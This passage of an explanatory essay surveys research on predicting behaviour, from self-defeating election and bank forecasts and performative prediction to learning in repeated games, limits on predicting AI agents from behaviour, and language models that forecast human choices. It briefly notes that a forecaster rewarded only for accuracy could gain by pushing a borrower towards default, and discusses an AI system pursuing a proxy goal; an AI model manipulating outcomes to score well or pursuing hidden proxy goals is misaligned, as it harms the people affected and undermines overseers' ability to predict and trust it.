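| 60% | 48% |
| 48% | 50.4% |
| 50.4% | 49.92% |

Each round of correction cuts the error to a fifth of its previous size and reverses its sign, because the curve has a slope of −0.2. Repeated correction fails if people react more strongly. With *s*(*p*) = 1.10 − 1.20*p* for forecasts near the middle, 50% is still self-consistent, but announcing 51% yields 48.8%, announcing 48.8% yields 51.4%, and the errors keep growing.

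A pollster who knew the reaction curve could solve the equation directly, but elections offer few chances to measure the curve. In the first example, a pollster who thought voters reacted half as strongly as they do would announce 54.5%. The candidate would get 49.1%, so the pollster would have named the wrong winner.

Scriven pointed out that Simon's method works only because the pollster knows how people would have voted without the forecast and how they will react to it, while the voters know neither. Ordinary voters gain nothing by learning that the pollster has adjusted the figure, since the adjustment already allows for their reaction. But a rich voter could commission the same research, work out the forecast, and pay to change the result.

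### Jumps, and more than one answer

Scriven's other objection to Simon was that reactions are not always continuous. Voters may not care whether a candidate is on 52% or 53%, but many care who is going to win, and the forecast winner changes at exactly 50%. Suppose a candidate would get 53% if the forecast showed defeat or a tie, and that voters worth 5 percentage points switch sides as soon as it shows victory. Then:

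- any forecast up to 50% produces a result of 53%;
- any forecast above 50% produces a result of 48%.

Any number the pollster announces will be wrong. If the pollster announces 53%, the candidate gets 48%, and if the pollster announces 48%, the candidate gets 53%. No forecast in between matches the result either, because the result minus the forecast jumps from +3 points to below −2 as the forecast rises above 50%. If only 2% of voters switched, the candidate would still win with 51%, and the pollster could correctly announce 51%. As Scriven noted, a correct forecast is impossible only if the group that switches is large enough to overturn the majority.

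The same problem arises with a single agent, such as Scriven turning his head. Suppose he turns left whenever the announced probability of "left" is below 50%, and right otherwise. Then no announced probability matches the actual one. If he instead tosses a coin when the announced probability is exactly 50%, a forecast of 50% becomes correct. That forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no skill, so an agent's randomness can make a correct public forecast possible without making it useful.

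Some reactions allow several self-consistent forecasts, meaning forecasts that would be correct if announced. Imagine a bank at which 2% of depositors withdraw their money if the published forecast of withdrawals is 10% or less, and 95% do so if it is 60% or more, with the share rising linearly in between. The self-consistent forecasts are 2%, about 19% and 95%. The middle one is unstable. Announcing 20% leads to withdrawals of 20.6%, announcing 20.6% leads to 21.7%, and repeated updates climb to 95%. Starting from 18%, they fall to 2%. Better data on the depositors would not help the forecaster decide which of the three to announce, because each would be correct if announced, so the forecaster is in effect choosing whether the bank fails. Ismael describes an extreme case of this freedom, in which an oracle is asked what answer it is about to display and any answer it displays is correct.

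Markets are harder to forecast publicly than the simple election example suggests. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. Jordan found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

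Research on repeated games offers a more hopeful result. A forecast of a Nash equilibrium is self-consistent, since no player gains by departing from it alone. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, by Kakade and Foster, describes a process in which a public algorithm forecasts the play in each round and all the players choose their best response to the forecast. The algorithm meets a slightly relaxed standard of calibration. Over time, the frequencies of the players' joint actions approach a mixture of Nash equilibria, and the forecasts are often close to one of them. The shared forecast matters because players left to predict each other can fail to learn how, as Foster and Young proved for some games between rational players.

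### Models that alter their own data

Many forecasts of behaviour now come from statistical models that organisations retrain on recent cases, and those cases may include people who have already reacted to the model. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this situation, which they called performative prediction. In a standard example, a bank charges more interest to borrowers it predicts have a high risk of default, which makes them more likely to default.

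The theory separates two properties that a model can have:

- A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that result from using it. Retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.
- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest average error of any model, when each is scored on the data that result from using that particular model.

Checking whether a model is stable means asking whether another model would fit the same data better, while checking whether it is optimal means also considering how the data would change if another model were used. In the election example, a forecast of 50% is both stable and optimal because it leaves no error. When events are uncertain, a model can have one property without the other.

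Suppose a bank assigns a borrower a default probability *p* and sets the interest rate from it, so that the true probability becomes *q* = 0.10 + 0.50*p*. The only self-consistent forecast, where *p* = *q*, is 20%, and it is stable. The expected Brier score is the sum of a learning term, (*p* − *q*)², and an irreducible term, *q*(1 − *q*). Here it simplifies to 0.10 + 0.30*p*.

| Forecast of default | True probability of default | Expected Brier score |
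|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |

The optimal forecast is 0%, although it is false. Announcing 0% adds 0.01 to the bank's calibration error, but cheaper credit makes default rarer and so easier to predict. The forecaster can therefore reduce even the "irreducible" part of the error, here from 0.16 to 0.09, by changing the borrower's circumstances.

Retraining moves the bank's forecast the other way. If the bank starts at 0% and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the default rate just observed, the forecast moves to 10%, 15%, 17.5% and on towards 20%. It ends up perfectly calibrated but with a worse Brier score. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if people's reactions are weak enough relative to the curvature of the error measure. For squared error in this example, the slope of the reaction must be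 less than 1 in absolute value, which is also the condition for repeated correction to work in the straight-line election example. They also showed, under similar assumptions, that stable and optimal models are close together when reactions are weak.

The Brier score rewards honesty only if forecasters can't influence the outcome. In the table, their influence happens to help the borrower. For a riskier borrower, whose true probability of default is 0.40 + 0.50*p* when the announced forecast is *p*, the self-consistent forecast is 80%, with an expected score of 0.16. Announcing 100% raises the chance of default to 90% and improves the score to 0.10. A forecaster paid only for accuracy would therefore do better by making this borrower more likely to default.

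## What rational agents can learn about each other by watching

Competitors watch each other, form expectations and act on them, and their rivals adjust in turn. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved that in some very simple games, two rational players never learn to predict each other well, however long they play and whatever method of learning they use.

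### Pennies and ice cream

Foster and Young use the game of matching pennies as an example. Once a day, two players, A and B, each turn a penny heads or tails up at the same moment. A wins if the pennies match and B wins if they differ. If the loser pays the winner a dollar, the only Nash equilibrium is for each to play heads with probability one half. Neither can then guess the other's next move, but each knows its probabilities, and Foster and Young count that as good prediction.

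They then replace the dollar with treats:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a Coke |
| A plays tails | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

Each player knows how much they enjoy each treat and how much they mind paying for one, but doesn't know the other player's tastes. These tastes never change, so it seems the players could learn them by watching each other.

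Suppose A wants to match B's choice of heads or tails, B wants to avoid a match, and both think only about today's round. For ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending on heads, so A expects tails. A then plays tails with certainty, because a strictly rational player takes the better option even if it is only slightly better. But if B is also a good predictor, B expects this and plays heads, so A's forecast fails. Thinking one step further and playing heads would not help A, because B would foresee that and play tails. Whatever definite moves they make, one player loses, and that player would have switched if they had predicted the other's move correctly.

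For both to predict well, then, at least one of them has to randomise, and the other has to know the odds roughly. A rational player randomises only when both moves are equally good. Suppose B values the chips at 1 and the Coke at 1.2, and values buying either treat for A at −1. If B expects A to play heads with probability *p*, then heads is worth 1 − 2*p* to B and tails is worth 2.2*p* − 1. These are equal only when *p* is exactly 10/21, or about 47.62%. B plays heads for certain if its forecast is 47.6%, and tails for certain if it is 47.7%.

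B's forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the moves so far. Ten days of play can go in only about a million ways, so B can hold at most about a million different forecasts on day eleven. But B's tastes could be any real numbers within some range, so the probability that they make B exactly indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true for A, and for every later day. So on any given day, at least one player is making a bad prediction.

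### Players who plan ahead

Jordan had already used this argument in 1993 for players who consider only the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who care about the future. This case is harder because patient players might settle, without randomising, into a pattern of threats and rewards that both can predict.

Their proof rules this out by looking at what each player can expect to win. The game is nearly zero-sum, and either player can get an average of about zero by tossing a coin every day, so if both predict well, neither can expect much more than zero. But if A were almost certain to play heads tomorrow, B would predict it, win that round, and toss coins ever after, which would give B expected winnings clearly above zero. So both must be randomising tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to the day after, and to any number of days in a row. Each player would then have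 to be exactly indifferent between playing heads for the whole stretch and playing tails for the whole stretch, which is impossible for almost all preferences the players could have.

The theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium uses every move. Each payoff includes a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range before play begins, and each player learns only the amounts added to their own payoffs. Both players optimise exactly, given their forecasts. They may be patient or impatient, but they must give the future somewhat less weight than the present. They learn about each other only from observed moves. Foster and Young put no restriction on the players' initial beliefs or how they update them.

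Let *p*ₜ be a player's forecast in round *t* that the opponent will play heads, and *q*ₜ the probability with which the opponent intends to do so. The player "learns to predict" if the average of (*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ)² over all rounds so far approaches zero as the game goes on. The player can still make bad forecasts, provided they become rare. This average is the learning error from the Brier score, so it does not penalise a player for failing to predict the outcome of a coin toss. Foster and Young proved that, for almost all payoffs, at least one player never learns to predict, and play never stays close to a Nash equilibrium. The theorem does not specify how large the remaining error is.

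Even ideal beliefs don't help a player predict the actual opponent. Foster and Young consider players whose forecasts are correct averages over all the tastes the opponent might still have, given the moves so far. If half of the remaining possible opponents would play heads tomorrow, the forecast is 50%. This is perfectly calibrated across those opponents, even though the actual opponent will definitely play one or the other.

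It is less clear how far this extends beyond games like matching pennies. Foster and Young also show that if the random amounts come from a normal distribution, then in any finite game there is some chance that someone never learns to predict. This is because normal distributions have no upper limit, so a large enough shock can turn any game into one like matching pennies. But that chance may be tiny, and it has little practical importance for two drivers choosing which side of the road to use.

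The argument from exact indifference depends on players optimising exactly. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players who are only almost rational. They hold a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy, test it often against recent moves and replace it when it fails, and their own strategies are always within a small margin of the best reply. Such a player can toss a coin when two moves are nearly equally good, so the argument no longer applies. Real people presumably don't notice tiny differences in payoff.

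Someone watching from outside may have an easier task than the players. In a simple learning rule known as fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent's past frequency of heads is the probability of heads in the next round, and chooses the best reply. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies approach the Nash equilibrium, so an onlooker could forecast with confidence that each player will play heads about half the time. Meanwhile, each player's forecast for the next round settles near 50%, although the opponent's next move is certain. The squared error is then about 0.25 in every round. (An onlooker who worked out the rule could predict every single move.)

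### A grain of truth

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) study players who start with a probability for each strategy that the opponent might be using for the whole game, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as they watch. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if both players give some positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy, then in the long run they predict each other accurately and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Beliefs that meet this condition are said to contain a "grain of truth".

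A small grain of truth is enough because the true strategy keeps predicting better than its competitors. Suppose a player gives a 1% chance to "always plays heads" and 99% to "tosses a fair coin". If the opponent always plays heads, the 1% grows to 56% after seven rounds and to 99.4% after fourteen. More generally, when each player has two moves, a player who starts by giving the true strategy a probability *w* can expect a total squared error of at most ½ ln(1/*w*) over the whole infinite game. For a probability of one in a thousand, this is about 3.5, so on average the forecast is off by at least ten percentage points in at most about 345 rounds. Starting from one in a million only doubles both limits.

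It is hard to find beliefs that allow for the opponent's actual strategy, because each player's strategy depends on that player's own beliefs. Nachbar (1997) showed in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that in many repeated games, players who optimise against suitably diverse beliefs will each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played.

Foster and Young illustrate the problem with their treats game. Suppose each player believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability, independently each day, and considers every probability from 0 to 1. In fact, both players respond to their estimates with a definite move, heads on some days and tails on others as the estimates change, so neither is choosing at random. Because each player considers only fixed probabilities, each keeps refining an estimate of the other's probability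 of heads and will never discover the mistake, however much data they collect.

Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, generalised the result by showing that, for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy three conditions together. Roughly, the conditions are that players can learn any strategy they consider possible, that those strategies include good replies to the players' beliefs, and that a player who considers one strategy also considers simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

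Some small sets of strategies give both players a grain of truth. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted to defect. Every strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects for ever. Whatever odds a player gives to the different rounds, the best reply is to cooperate until the opponent's defection seems close enough and then defect first, which is also a strategy in the set. Each player therefore gives some probability to the strategy the other actually uses, and they end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

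Adding tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, puts the best reply outside the set of strategies. Leike and colleagues say this is typical. An agent that works out the best reply to everything it considers possible usually has to be more powerful than anything in that set, so the set excludes opponents as powerful as the agent itself. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that avoids this.

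Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replied that Nachbar's requirement was too strong. Players need to be able to learn only the strategies that it would be optimal to play, not every strategy they consider possible. With this weaker requirement, rational learning works in an important class of games that includes coordination games. That makes sense, because a player who wants to match a willing partner has no reason to change their action when the partner predicts it.

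### Agents that predict themselves

Leike and colleagues wanted a set that contained every strategy a computer program could follow, along with the best replies to beliefs about the set. But if agent A predicts an equally capable agent B by running a copy of B, that copy has to run a copy of A in turn, and the two agents face much the same problem as Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider.

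Leike and colleagues stop the regress by giving all the players access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is this program more than 50% likely to output heads?" The percentage can vary, and the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above the stated percentage and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

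That last rule makes the oracle possible. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, then outputs whichever the oracle called less likely. Like Scriven's head-turner, the program would falsify any definite answer, so the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin. The program then outputs heads half the time, and the oracle has broken no rule.

The 2016 paper did not fully prove the result that was said to settle Kalai and Lehrer's original question. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point this out and supply the proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Leike and Taylor co-wrote both papers. Players who know the game, optimise exactly and share a reflective oracle will eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, if they care little about the future, they end up choosing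 heads or tails at random with roughly equal probability.

This doesn't contradict Foster and Young, because the assumptions differ. Wyeth and colleagues explain that their strategies and payoffs come from a list that programs can compute, so a payoff can't be changed by an arbitrary real number. The oracle can also influence the players' calculations enough to make two moves exactly equal in value, so the ties that have probability zero in the treats game are possible here. Nachbar's result assumes that for every randomising strategy the set contains a suitable deterministic one, which isn't true of the oracle's set.

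No one can build a reflective oracle. A program can approximate one, and its answers eventually get as close as one likes, but no one can tell whether they are close yet. The proof also depends on all players having the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see why competing players should. They speculate that this assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind.

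Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the same device for agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as everyone else's, and what it learns about itself can be evidence about others. This evidence is useful when agents resemble each other, for instance as copies of one AI model, and it can also change how they act.

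In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Let *s* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whatever that choice is. The expected payoff is 3*s* for cooperating and 5 − 4*s* for defecting, so an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of the other's cooperates whenever *s* is above about 71%. Classical game theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is rational. To predict such agents, an observer needs to know which kind of reasoning they use and how similar they believe they are.

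*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) applies the older theory to AI agents based on language models. If the agents have a grain of truth, update their beliefs about opponents roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and learn over time to give the best reply, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium without special training. The proof avoids Nachbar's objection by requiring correct predictions only along the path the game actually takes, as Norman does, and by excluding some adversarial games where the impossibility remains. Experiments are needed to determine whether actual language models meet these conditions.

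### What one setting reveals about another

Predicting only the course that a game really takes is a serious restriction. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two agents are playing matching pennies without knowing it. The agent that wins when the pennies match keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while its opponent always plays heads. Both started out almost certain that any departure from their routine would bring them nothing ever again. The first agent wins two rounds in three and could win them all by sticking to heads. The second could also win every round, by playing tails, tails, heads. Each predicts its own winnings correctly and is quite wrong about what would happen if it did something else, so neither ever experiments. (Leike and colleagues' remedy is to have the agents draw a hypothesis at random from their beliefs from time to time and act on it for a while, which forces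 them to explore.)

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out what an agent's behaviour in one environment reveals about its choices in another, with AI systems in mind. In their analysis, the agent has a world model, an internal representation of how its actions lead to outcomes, and chooses whatever that model implies is best on average. The agent is also "grounded", which means that it is right about the effects of all its possible actions in the original environment. The observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited data on its actions and their results, but can't see its world model.

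An agent is *weakly predictable* in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some alternative is better in every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one. With only two actions, the definitions are equivalent.

In their medical example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which also affects recovery, takes two values, again coded 0 and 1. The system has learned these recovery rates:

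| | Blood pressure 1 (40% of patients) | Blood pressure 0 (60%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 100% | 33% | 60% |

Now the system has to treat people who are also taking a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to 1. The observer can't tell which treatment the system will prefer, even though treatment 1 was better overall and was never worse in either group.

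The second drug changes nothing for the 40% whose blood pressure was 1 anyway. All of them recover with treatment 1 and half with treatment 0, so they add 40 percentage points to the overall recovery rate with treatment 1 and 20 with treatment 0. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure, and they may differ from the first group in fitness or in some other unrecorded way. The overall recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 100% with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0.

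Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the table above and disagree about the second drug:

| Recovery with the second drug | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| According to world model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| According to world model 2 | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. The two systems behaved identically before the second drug became available.

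The "preference gap" is the advantage in average outcome that the agent expects from one action over another. It could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. The observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these minimums were above zero. The data still narrow the possible range, since both minimums would be −1 without any data.

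A smaller change of environment would help the observer, because the agent is predictable when the new situation was already common in the old environment. If a share *z* of the original patients had blood pressure 1, with the same recovery rates in that group, the first minimum would be 1.5*z* − 1. When *z* is above two thirds, this minimum is positive and the observer can be sure that the agent will choose treatment 1. More data of the same kind would not help, because the observer already has an unlimited supply.

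Seeing the agent in several environments also narrows the bounds, particularly if someone has experimented there with some of the variables that are about to change. Knowledge of causes narrows them too. Suppose the observer and the system both know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. Patients whose blood pressure the drug has set to 1 will then respond like those whose blood pressure was 1 naturally. The expected recovery rates become 100% and 50%, and the system will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, in which a recorded variable accounts for any common cause, also gives strictly tighter bounds. The original data can't confirm the assumption, so the observer needs some other reason to believe it.

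Other changes make prediction harder:

| Situation | Minimum advantage of treatment 1 | Minimum advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The basic example | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's beliefs about the original environment are slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues a proxy for health | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| No second drug, but an older population, 90% with blood pressure 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
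| Something affecting blood pressure has changed, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

In the second row, the system's probabilities may differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total. In the third, the system has picked up a goal of its own that counts at least 90% of healthy patients as healthy. The row for the older population covers patients whose blood pressure is 1, and its figures are cautious, so the true minimums may be higher. The last row holds for any agent and any data. If the observer knows only that something has changed, past behaviour cannot rule out any action. An agent that sometimes accepts a slightly worse option is also harder to predict, because the minimum must then exceed some margin instead of zero.

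An observer cannot infer some of an agent's beliefs from its behaviour, even in the original environment. In Bellot and colleagues' definition, an agent considers a decision fair if it thinks the same person would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Any observed behaviour is compatible with an agent that believes its decisions are fair and with one that believes they are very unfair. Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. From the overall recovery rates alone, an observer can conclude that the system believes treatment 1 harms at most 40% of patients, meaning that they do not recover but would have with treatment 0.

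These bounds don't apply to the pennies game, because the causal models behind them leave out feedback. The bounds also require data on every action in every kind of situation, including actions the agent thinks are worse. A system that is still exploring will provide this data, but once it gives everyone treatment 1, its behaviour no longer reveals anything about how it expects treatment 0 to work. A very regular agent may therefore be easy to predict in familiar conditions and hard to predict when conditions change.

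## Laboratory experiments on predicting people's choices

Laboratory conditions are about the best that forecasters will ever get. Participants choose from a short list, the researcher has a record of everything they saw, and many other people have already faced the same choice. If Bellot and colleagues are right, past behaviour should be most informative in familiar conditions like these. The predictions in these experiments range from a few seconds to about two weeks ahead.

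### One choice ahead

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wrote out 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. They trained Llama 3.1, a general language model from Meta, further on this text and called the result Centaur. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees the winnings after each pick. Centaur computes a probability for each possible next choice from the instructions and everything the participant has seen and done so far.

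Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Their score is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A lower score is better, and this measure penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does.

| Forecaster | Average score | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
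|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised psychological models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

The last column converts the score into a probability, e^(−score), which is not the share of choices guessed correctly. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that the comparison was a little unfair to the specialised models. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each person separately, but here they used one set of parameters for all participants.

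Much of the remaining error may be irreducible. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. Adding participants helped less and less. Four successive doublings of the data improved one model's score by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008. Oh and Gobet think the models are close to a ceiling set by the randomness in people's choices. If so, the models could be used to estimate irreducible error with little compute. They acknowledge that the training method might instead be causing the ceiling.

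The ceiling applies only to experiments of a kind the models have seen. The eight models that Oh and Gobet compared most closely scored between 0.79 and 1.03 on eighteen new experiments, and between 0.51 and 0.54 on familiar ones. The new experiments may be harder, so comparing the trained models with untrained ones is more informative. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained model on familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

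Centaur did well on the new tasks that Binz and colleagues chose. In one, a game with three options when the most similar game in its training had two, Centaur scored 0.42 and the specialised model 0.98, where lower is better. Guessing at random would score 1.10, so the specialised model barely beat chance and was a weak comparison. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test by Centaur's makers on a larger collection of experiments, covering 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training, Centaur predicted people better than untrained Llama did by 0.28 standard deviations, a real but fairly small improvement.

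All these scores also depend on a fixed list of options, with participants pressing one of two or three keys. Outside the laboratory, the same person could refuse to play, ask a friend or do something the forecaster had not thought of.

### Habit or understanding?

People tend to repeat their choices, so a model might predict their next choice from their past ones without using any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from using these sequences of past choices.

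Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J", Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the past choices, it still beat those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't understand instructions and relies on superficial cues, although every change made its predictions worse.

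The test with the false order to answer "J" is less damaging to Centaur than it looks. A model of someone who read that order should answer "J" every time. But Centaur was meant to predict a participant who never saw the order and whose recorded choices plainly don't follow it, so a good forecaster would ignore it too.

Oh and Gobet ran a broader test with their own models on 27 experiments. With the instructions deleted, the models kept 84% of their improvement over chance. With what participants saw and won blanked out (so that "50 points" became "some points"), they did worse than random guessing. Past choices alone are therefore not enough on average, even if they are on a few tasks. But the size of the drop probably overstates how much the missing information matters. A model that only lacked information could still guess at random, so one that does worse must be making confident mistakes,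 perhaps because the blanked text is so unlike the text it was trained on.

### Many choices ahead

A predictor's reliance on habit matters more when it predicts further ahead. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap after 50 picks. A participant picks the first machine 55 times, notices the change, and picks the second machine for the remaining 45. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 picks that follow the first. But if the rule is used to predict the whole session from the first pick, it predicts the first machine every time and gets the last 45 picks wrong.

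Namazova and colleagues used a game like this to test Centaur. They fed its own choices back to it, so that each prediction built on the previous ones. Centaur responded only weakly when the machines swapped, and in some runs it never left the first machine. Untrained Llama, which was worse at predicting the next pick, came closer to the right pattern when running freely. (The standard of comparison in this game was a simple artificial learner, not people.)

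They also tried a game in which people explore more when they have more picks left. Centaur's free-running choices didn't show this pattern. But Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored in about the same way as people in this game, and won 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people. The two teams summarised the choices differently, and a model can match people's average winnings without matching how their choices change during the game.

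Other critics changed the experiments. According to *Centaur: A model without a theory*, simple manipulations and absurd instructions make Centaur behave in ways no person would. The University of Bristol reports that Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. So even if a model predicts the next choice in a stable experiment very well, that is weak evidence that it can predict a longer sequence of choices or choices in an altered setting.

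### The same person two weeks later

Centaur's only information about a participant comes from one session. In the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, adding facts such as age, gender, nationality and education changed the accuracy of various language models by no more than 0.02 standard deviations in either direction.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much richer information. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views. The participants then answered survey questions, took a personality test, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. They repeated all of these two weeks later. In the latest version, from November 2026, the researchers gave each person's material to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, and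 told it to answer as that person. The table covers 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The survey answers given to the model excluded the questions it had to predict.

| Forecast of each person's answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
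| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographic facts were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Using the interview raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, and most of that gain remained when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript. Part of the gain comes from looking up answers in the transcripts. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten and give grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

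The first version of the study became known for a figure of 85%, which *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* repeats. This figure is the simulations' accuracy divided by the rate at which participants repeated their own answers. By the same calculation, the newer numbers give the best simulation without special training 92%, but predicting the most common answer already gets 75%. The simulation therefore covers two thirds of the distance from that baseline to the participants' own consistency.

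A forecaster can in principle predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them, so the rate at which people agree with themselves isn't a strict ceiling on forecasting accuracy. If someone is asked the same question twice and each time independently has an 80% chance of answering "yes", their two answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A forecaster who always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time.

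Two rounds of answers also can't show how quickly prediction gets worse. If people disagree with their earlier answers only because they answer carelessly, agreement will still be about 79.5% after a year. If they disagree because they change their minds, and a yes-or-no answer has the same chance of flipping every two weeks, agreement will fall to about 54% after ten weeks, close to the 50% expected by chance. The actual rate of decline is presumably somewhere in between, and a third round would help to estimate it.

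The interviews also improved predictions of personality. The correlation between simulated and actual traits rose from 0.73 with demographic facts to 0.86 with interviews and surveys, compared with 0.95 when people took the test twice. The interviews did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which people decided, for instance, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting that everyone would make the sample's average choice gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they repeated the games. The simulated people were more inclined than the real people to maximise their earnings.

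What people say about themselves seems to predict their survey answers well but their choices with money poorly. Similarly, in a study LaPiere published in 1934, most of the hotels and restaurants that answered his questionnaire said they would not accept Chinese guests, though nearly all had served a Chinese couple months earlier. The games used real money, but far less than is at stake in buying a house or changing jobs, so they don't show how well anyone could predict such decisions.

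### What an experiment will find

A government considering a new letter to taxpayers needs to know how much the letter will change their behaviour on average, not what each of them will do. Researchers call this average change the treatment effect. Averages are easier to predict than individual behaviour, but a change in an average can be small compared with the errors in predicting it.

In an early study, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

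Tests on many experiments gave more mixed results. When Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate 154 psychology experiments, it reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Chen and colleagues report about 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics. *The AI interviewer* summarises both studies. *Simulating Public Opinion* puts the number of field experiments at 319 and adds that accuracy was lower for studies about gender and for those outside the West.

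These percentages need a baseline. Journals prefer results that confirm the researchers' hypothesis, so always predicting that the hypothesis is right would probably score well too. Interactions are harder to guess that way, which may be one reason the models did worse on them. A model may also have read about a published experiment during its training.

In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations got the order of the effects nearly right, with a correlation of 0.92, but typically made the effects 4.9 times too large. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who relied on such a simulation to plan an experiment would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

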